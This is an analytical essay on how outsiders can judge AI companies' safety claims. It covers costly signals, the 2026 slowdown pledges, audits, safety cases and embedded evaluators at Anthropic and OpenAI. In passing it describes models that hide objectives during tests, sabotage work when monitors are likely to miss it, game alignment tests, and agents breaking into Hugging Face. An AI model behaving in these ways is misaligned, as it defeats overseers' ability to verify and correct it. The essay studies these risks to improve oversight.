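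Listeners also draw weaker conclusions from silence than they should. In laboratory experiments published in 2021 by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people with poor results tended to keep quiet, and the people judging them overestimated those results.

Frontier developers run many tests, and outsiders rarely know which ones. A company that publishes nothing about whether its model can help make biological weapons may have had a bad result, skipped the test or decided that the details would help an attacker. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage calls for confidence that a developer's statements about risk are complete as well as accurate. He adds that disclosing the information needed to show this may compromise security, privacy or trade secrets.

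### Costly signals

A developer can also try to earn belief with a costly signal, an act that people believe because someone who did not mean it would lose too much by doing it. Political scientists developed the idea to explain how governments make threats and promises credible. They distinguish four types by when the sender takes the loss and whether its later conduct changes the size of that loss.

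| Type of signal | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct on the cost | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test every new model before release |
| Sunk costs | At the start | None | Building a large testing laboratory |
| Instalment costs | Over time | None | Keeping accounts of how the company uses its AI chips, year after year |
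| Reducible costs | At the start | The sender can earn some of the money back | Designing a model whose reasoning people can inspect, which may save on safety work later |

Listeners can use a signal to tell careful companies from careless ones only if the careless ones find it too expensive to copy. Suppose that looking careful is worth $1 billion to any company, through extra sales and lighter regulation. A careless company will then spend up to $1 billion on a testing laboratory, and a careful company has no reason to spend more, so listeners can't tell them apart by their laboratories. A promise backed by a $5 billion penalty can distinguish them. A careful company will make the promise because it expects to pay nothing, but a careless one will refuse if it thinks the chance of detection is above 20%, since its expected penalty is then more than $1 billion.

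A promise is only as credible as the means of detecting a breach. Brundage suggests paying people anywhere in the world who expose false claims, for example when a laboratory deceives its auditors about which model they are testing. Some promises are too vague for anyone to detect a breach. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Since he named no test result that would lead the company to that conclusion, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had broken the promise.

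Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the harder case of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk and instalment costs work poorly here, because an aggressive country has even more to gain than a restrained one from seeming harmless and would be willing to incur them. Tying hands works somewhat better, but a country that had become overwhelmingly powerful might no longer care about its reputation. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as assets that a country deposits with someone else and gets back only if it keeps its word, although the deposit might have to be enormous.

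Patell and Guest also point out that a country's intentions can change. A sincere promise is less reliable if different people will be in charge when it has to be kept, or if the same people want different things once they have power. They were writing about governments, but both difficulties apply to a company that expects to build superintelligence. The company may make a safety commitment sincerely and still abandon it when it is close to succeeding.

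### *Decoding Intentions* and the dispute at OpenAI

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in October 2023. Toner worked at the centre and sat on OpenAI's board.

One of the brief's examples was the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Writing a frank system card takes time and gives critics a list of the model's faults. The brief found that researchers received the card well, but it did less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety. People were paying more attention to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched four months earlier without a comparable safety report. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a modest "research preview" of a model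 that other customers were already using, but it set off a rush among competitors, and the brief criticised the hype and the possible "race to the bottom" in safety, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. The brief interpreted this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid "frantic corner-cutting", and classed the delay as an instalment cost because the company could never recover what it gave up by waiting.

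The delay was stronger evidence of caution than a system card would be, because a company that cared mainly about sales might well publish a system card but would seldom let a rival be first to a new market. Still, a small company might also delay because it isn't ready to serve millions of users, so the delay was weaker evidence than it would have been from an established business.

Sam Altman objected to the brief. In an email that The New York Times saw and Futurism quoted, he told colleagues that he and Toner weren't "on the same page on the damage of all this". The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and Altman wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". He was right, because listeners expect a director to defend the company and so reasonably take a director's criticism more seriously than an outsider's.

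Toner later said that Altman had lied to other board members to try to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). She said that after years of such conduct, she and the three other directors who dismissed him that November had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them. Altman returned within five days and Toner left the board. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. Toner has an obvious stake in her account, though The New Yorker's source also described Altman setting directors against one another over the brief.

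Anthropic's restraint in 2022 did not determine what it did later. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, includes the charge that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. The company later released Claude 3 Opus and other models it called frontier models. In February 2026, it revised its safety policy and raised $30 billion. The newsletter article *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that nobody had to lie for this to happen, because the company had sound reasons to drop a commitment that had become a disadvantage. Patell and Guest's worry about changing intentions fits these events better than the theory that the early restraint was fake.

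### The executives' calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the leaders of four rival AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the timeline. Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. An hour later, Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening.

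Amodei gave two reasons. He said that around that summer AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

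Four endorsements in one day count as four separate pieces of evidence only if the speakers reached their views independently. Three of these executives were responding to the first, and all four were under the same public pressure. Their statements also required little of them, because a company that asks for limits on every developer gives up nothing unless the limits take effect. The exception was Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators whether or not anyone else did.

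The same night, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The start moved from November to January, mainly to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's argument that the delay is "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic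 also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better models. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated how long these steps would delay AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. If the company kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is automating AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to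 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Because they used the same model, their result isn't an independent check on Lifland's. Both sets of estimates fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

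A delay can be a costly signal even if it does little for safety, because a signal's strength depends on what the sender gives up. Anthropic may lose customers if it releases a product six weeks late. But if it reaches the most powerful systems only two or three days later than it otherwise would, it has given up almost nothing in the race it describes as dangerous. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will accept losing business than that it will let a rival build superintelligence first.

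Outsiders also have trouble confirming that Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since the company might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake. A third thought Amodei would not sacrifice the company's reputation for such a small gain, unless superintelligence was only months away. Patell and Guest found this same weakness in promises backed by reputation.

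### The critics' case

Critics doubted the companies' motives well before the training delay. The simplest suspicion is that warnings of danger help sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that investors who have paid for the most powerful technology in history want to hear that they got it, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He thinks the risks can be real and the warnings can still serve as advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it, and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

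Anthropic has given this argument some support. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a July commercial about asking "hard questions" that alludes to the danger. In April, five months before he joined the call for a slowdown, Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview fear-based marketing.

Serazio's research also contains some evidence against his argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If fear reliably sold the product, we would expect companies to use it more often in their commercials. The warnings may still appeal to investors, who want different things than customers do.

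The companies needed those investors. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and by June it had filed confidentially for a share listing. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, reports that both companies used the attention to Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious market leaders when they wanted new capital. This explanation fits poorly with Altman's announcement on 12 September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He could also have decided to wait because the stock market was unsettled, so the postponement is only moderate evidence of sincerity.

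Other critics see a bid for regulatory capture. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argued that Amodei's proposals for audits and risk assessments impose fixed costs that large developers can absorb and small ones can't. An audit that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, and half if it earns $20 million. Sacks was especially worried about the many small custom models that businesses use.

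The strength of this objection depends on which companies the law would cover. Amodei's waiting period applies to new frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so it wouldn't affect a firm that adapts a small model for accountants, but it could hurt a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates worry about small models, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards, so exempting them would have drawbacks too.

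A person can accept the charge of regulatory capture and still want regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticises Trump for saying that none is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have embraced safety to avoid a harsher crackdown, such as the ban on the most advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. Both arguments are reasons for legislators to take advice on the details from people who aren't subject to the rules, but neither implies that the danger is invented.

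Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk puts the industry in a more comfortable position. It moves the conversation away from data centres, surveillance, hacking incidents and the use of AI in war, where AI systems already help to kill people. In the experiments, extinction headlines did not reduce readers' concern about present harms, but that result doesn't fully address her complaint, which is about what companies choose to discuss. Hacking incidents are a poor example, though, because Amodei made the Hugging Face break-in one of his two main reasons for slowing down, and OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to want people to forget it.

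### Replies to the charge of self-interest

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all these stories "clearly false". He points out that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have begun warning the public, while Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried.

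Alexander also shows that some executives had the same fears before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long discussion of the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he wasn't working in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley told The New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the idea would help the company raise money.

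This history is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to support a share price. But someone who has worried about superintelligence since 2013 would quite likely warn about it in 2026 whatever Anthropic's latest models did, so his warning is little evidence that the danger grew that year. A change of mind is more informative. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and that the events of the summer had convinced him it now made sense. A critic can answer that the summer also brought a planned share listing and an election campaign.

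The independent experts' warnings don't have that problem, so a listener who distrusts the companies can rely on them for the general argument about risk. But few outsiders have examined the unreleased models, so listeners still need the companies' testimony about those. According to VandeHei and Allen, Axios reported just before Thanksgiving that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. A statement like that hurts a company that wants to sell those models, so it deserves more weight than a general remark that AI is powerful.

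Alexander also argues that such a corporate plot would be incredibly stupid. President Trump had dismissed the talk of risk as a "HOAX" designed to help China, so the companies were asking for regulation from a government that didn't want to regulate. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed nothing. But companies do make bad bets, and these companies may have been thinking of the next Congress.

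### What each explanation predicts

Executives would give warnings out of either sincerity or self-interest, so listeners can't use more warnings to tell the two motives apart. Sacks was right to look for something that insincere companies would be less likely to do. But his test is better at confirming sincerity than at refuting it, because a sincere company also has reasons to keep building AI, such as the competitive pressure employees described in *Pacing the Frontier*. In one commenter's example on StanislavKrym's post, Amodei thinks AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does, so stopping alone would make things worse.

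Suppose a sincere company would slow down on its own 30% of the time and an insincere one 10% of the time. A listener who starts out 50% confident that the company is sincere should become 75% confident if it slows down, but should drop only to 44% if it doesn't. Sacks's "we'll know" was therefore too strong. Anthropic's six-week delay only partly passes the test. It should raise a listener's estimate by less than this example suggests, because an insincere company would accept such a short delay more readily than a real slowdown.

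The explanations differ more clearly on which rules the companies will support. If the companies want to capture regulation, they should favour fixed costs that burden small competitors and resist limits that bind the largest firms. Lifland recommends one such limit, a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development, which would cost a small start-up nothing. Amodei disagrees with him about how promising a cap is, and prefers to let the government block models that become more capable without matching improvements in safety. That preference fits the capture theory, but he may simply think a cap would work badly. The waiting period he proposes is harder to explain as capture, because it would slow the leading developers most.

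If the warnings are mainly marketing, companies would probably stop giving them when they frighten customers or lower the share price. A sincere company would probably keep giving them and publish damaging facts about particular products, including facts the law doesn't require it to disclose. As of early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet faced that choice as listed companies.

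## How outsiders can check a safety claim

To check a safety claim, outsiders need to know which harm the developer is ruling out, for which models and uses, and on what evidence. They also need to see that evidence, or trust someone who has seen it.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated AI research and development. The claim is about a specific danger and a specific set of models, so someone could in principle show it is false. Anthropic published a redacted version of the report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also read a private version and saw extensive other data, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Other outsiders have to rely partly on METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

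OpenAI has chosen four claims for assessment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, strong tests do not elicit such subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims need different kinds of evidence. A single logged attempt would refute the claim about internal use, but a log without any attempts supports it only if the log is complete. The claim about detection covers attempts that may never have happened, so the evaluators may have to stage some.

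Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on alignment tests may have learned to game them. This objection is strong against claims about what behaviour training encouraged, but weaker against claims about what a company did, such as whether it tested every model it promised to test.

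### What a clean run of tests can show

Developers often support a safety claim with tests in which nothing went wrong. If a model fails with probability p on each use, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely, so a tester who sees one can rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

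(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a model that people use ten million times a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
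| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but a tester can't tell from 1,000 clean trials whether the model never fails or fails 10,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester would need 30 million clean trials, equal to three days of the model's use. A company might tolerate 30,000 rude answers a day, but not 30,000 sets of working instructions for a biological weapon.

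Real tests usually prove less than the rule suggests. Suppose a tester writes 20 scenarios and rewords each one 50 times to get 1,000 trials. If rewording never changes the model's response, the tester has in effect run only 20 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%. Real use also differs from testing, since attackers search for prompts that work and customers give models longer and stranger tasks than testers do. A dangerous situation that arises once in 10,000 uses may never appear in the tests, but would arise 1,000 times a day in a model used 10 million times a day. Models may also recognise a test and behave better than in real use.

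Testers can compensate by concentrating on hard cases, where failure is most likely. If a model is at least 100 times as likely to fail on hard cases as in ordinary use, 1,000 clean trials on hard cases imply a failure rate of at most 0.003% in ordinary use. Testers then have to justify the factor of 100, which is difficult for a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as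 much as on the model, and testers who see only the model can't assess whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, based on test results and facts about procedures, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required operators of offshore oil and gas installations to write them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. An operator has to identify the main hazards and show how it controls them, and a government regulator decides whether to accept the case.

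Here is a skeleton for an invented AI model, with invented numbers:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Staff can use the model as a coding agent on the company's network for three months with little risk that it will sabotage their work |
| First step of the argument | The model rarely attempts sabotage |
| Evidence | No attempts in 1,000 varied test tasks, so a rate of at most 0.3% |
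| Second step | Monitors catch most attempts |
| Evidence | Testers staged 400 attempts and the monitors missed 20, or 5% |
| Third step | Staff can undo an attempt that the monitors catch before it does serious harm |
| Evidence | Drills in which staff shut the model down and restored its work |

If the monitors miss 5% of attempts and the model makes them in 0.3% of tasks, undetected sabotage occurs in 0.015% of tasks. If staff give the model 100,000 tasks a day, that is 15 times a day. This is a worst plausible figure, but the company still has to explain why it would be acceptable or gather better evidence. Readers can see where the argument is weak, and someone who disagrees can say which step is wrong.

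The multiplication also depends on an assumption, not stated in the table, that the monitors are no more likely to miss a real attempt than a staged one. A capable model might attempt sabotage only when it expects the monitors to miss it, and undetected attempts could then reach 300 a day. Safety cases often fail because two safeguards that look separate fail together.

Outsiders can test such a step directly. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March and found several. A company relying on its own confidence in its monitors would have overestimated them.

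Other safety cases fail because their writers have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the case had missed the key dangers and left about 40% of the hazards it listed unresolved. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the case as paperwork. An AI company under pressure to release a model also has a reason to start by assuming that the model is safe.

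OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it also required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Reviewing models at each stage addresses part of Apollo Research's complaint about testing only finished models. But OpenAI has no equivalent of the British regulator, which can refuse to accept an operator's case. OpenAI says the outside assessments it announced that month complement its safety cases, and one assessor will see some of the documentation.

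A safety case can also go out of date. The skeleton above covers one model doing one job for three months. If the company retrains the model or connects it to new tools, the results from the 1,000 test tasks may no longer apply.

### Frontier AI auditing

Companies can't publish all the evidence behind a safety case, because some of it would help attackers or rivals. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors already do for investors. The auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

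The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, since a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. Auditors would need to see inside the models, follow how the company trains them and divides its computing power, read records of its decisions and interview its staff. Some auditors might read the most sensitive material only on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements.

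Readers can learn little from an audit unless they know how far the auditor had to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. They recommend the first as a baseline for all frontier AI. It matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper sets the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

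On this scale, a developer that lies carefully could still pass the best kind of audit available today. The levels make that limit explicit to expert readers, but customers may hear only that an auditor approved the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that published reports should state their level of assurance and the assumptions behind their conclusions, and that the conclusions should lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. An audit of a model that changes every few weeks might lapse before most people hear about it.

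To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would make them disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. Standard terms would stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also urge research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they check, and propose an official body to audit the auditors. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the demand for audits, but they are also among the few people who know from experience what such work requires.

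### What behavioural tests cannot verify

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from May, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), gives reasons to doubt that auditors can settle the most important questions by watching what models do. Suppose one model has a hidden objective and conceals it whenever anyone tests it, while another has no hidden objective. A clean test result is equally likely from either model (a likelihood ratio of 1), so even a million clean trials should not make a listener more confident that a model has no hidden objective. The rule of three doesn't help, because it only limits how often the model fails under test conditions.

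Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if independent people can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for claims about bias or whether a model has a particular skill, but they object to using the same tests to show that a model has no hidden objectives and isn't deceptive.

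They then compare what laws and guidelines seem to require with what independent evaluators can usually see. The two don't fully match in any of the seven examples they discuss in detail. They rate California's SB 53 worst because, in their reading, its provisions on catastrophic risk presuppose evidence from inside the models, which evaluators don't normally get. The state's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside parties to judge whether a model was safe, but legislators left that requirement out of SB 53. Singapore's testing scheme does best because behavioural tests can check many of the properties it covers.

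These ratings depend on Seth and Sankarapu's reading of each text. Legislators can require a company to describe and publish its safeguards without assuming that anyone can prove a model has no hidden aims. They may only want a record they can later hold the company to.

They propose giving evaluators access to models' internal activity. One tool for examining it is a linear probe, a simple statistical test trained to recognise a pattern such as the one that accompanies lying. In research they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even a 1% false-alarm rate matters when deception is rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of deceptive responses will flag 950 of them in every million responses, along with 9,990 honest ones. More than nine in ten alarms will be false, so someone has to investigate them to find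 the real ones.

Internal evidence has a similar weakness to behavioural tests. Researchers train and validate probes on known examples of deception, and a model might deceive people in a way that produces a different pattern. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the study of models' internal workings is not yet mature enough to close the gap by itself. They argue convincingly that a clean behavioural record does not prove that a model has no hidden objectives. But behavioural tests can fall short of verification and still provide some evidence about models that are bad at recognising tests or keeping up a pretence. The tests can also reveal danger, because one confirmed act of sabotage refutes a claim that a model never attempts it.

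Seth and Sankarapu's argument doesn't refute the proposal for auditing, which includes access to models' internals and training. But the proposal's assurance levels measure how well an auditor can detect a dishonest company, while Seth and Sankarapu are concerned about a dishonest model. An auditor with complete access to an honest company could still reach the wrong conclusion if the model had deceived the company too.

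### METR at Anthropic

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Evaluators who work inside a developer on these terms are called embedded evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

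On 5 November METR published two reports that give a first indication of how outside checks work. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The review made public an unwelcome judgment that readers could not have learned from Anthropic.

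According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so outsiders couldn't check those conclusions for themselves. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A year earlier, METR had judged the redactions in another Anthropic report justified on balance.

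Anthropic said that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, because in Ding's model news of a developer's progress makes a rival speed up. But METR was assessing how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. Almost any strong evidence of danger on that subject is also a clue to how Anthropic works so fast, so the redaction rule will tend to remove it. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

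METR relies on donations and does not depend on Anthropic for money, although AI companies have supplied it with access to their models and tokens to use them. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part more clearly than the operational part, since its embedded staff work in Anthropic's offices with Anthropic's equipment.

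The standard is harder to apply to Accenture, a consulting company that also evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits commercially when they have confidence in the technology. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, or what embedded evaluators should be able to see and report.

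### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman also promised "employee level" access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models) and Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz agreed, though he was glad OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to.

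Three of the arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, continuing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
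| Public reports | No company veto | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three evaluators can tell readers when such limits have affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work is essential. Without that right, readers couldn't tell a report that left out its most alarming findings from a reassuring one.

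In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail and warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides the devices. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

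The most serious restriction concerns models that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce will examine at least one of these but can't publish any results about it. If that model turned out to deceive its users, the board committee would find out, but the public wouldn't, at least from Transluce. The public has good reason to want news about unreleased models, because the Hugging Face break-in began with a problem that arose before release. The committee may act on bad news it hears in private, which would be very valuable, but this doesn't help an outsider decide whether to believe OpenAI.

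Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI explicitly protects unfavourable findings, but it restricts how evaluators can use conversations with employees. If an employee tells them about a problem, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it by other means. This prevents them from reporting office rumours as findings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over information that employee-level access was supposed to provide. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can report this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

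METR has more freedom at OpenAI than Transluce has in one respect, because it will set its own priorities when it looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire's work is closer to technical help, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that the company may want to buy has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if Goodfire declined.

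Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal for software flaws, which attackers could exploit before they are fixed. It makes less sense when evaluators find that a company broke a promise, because nobody can exploit that finding and the delay only spares the company embarrassment.

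### How auditors and bank examiners lose their independence

Both companies' arrangements are new, but accountants and bank examiners have checked powerful organisations from the inside for decades. Some of their worst failures happened when they had good access to the facts.

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon afterwards. The auditors could see more of Enron's accounts than any investor, but refusing to approve them would have put $52 million a year at risk. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, although companies still pay their own auditors. It also created a board to inspect audit firms, and Brundage and colleagues propose a body modeled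 on that board to oversee AI auditors.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, shows how much an audit's accuracy can depend on how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't separate the effect of the payments from that of the rechecking.

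METR and Transluce have less of a conflict of interest over payment than Andersen or the ordinary Gujarat auditors did. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, rather than having them assigned by someone else, and can choose others next time. An evaluator that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason to be agreeable even if it takes no money.

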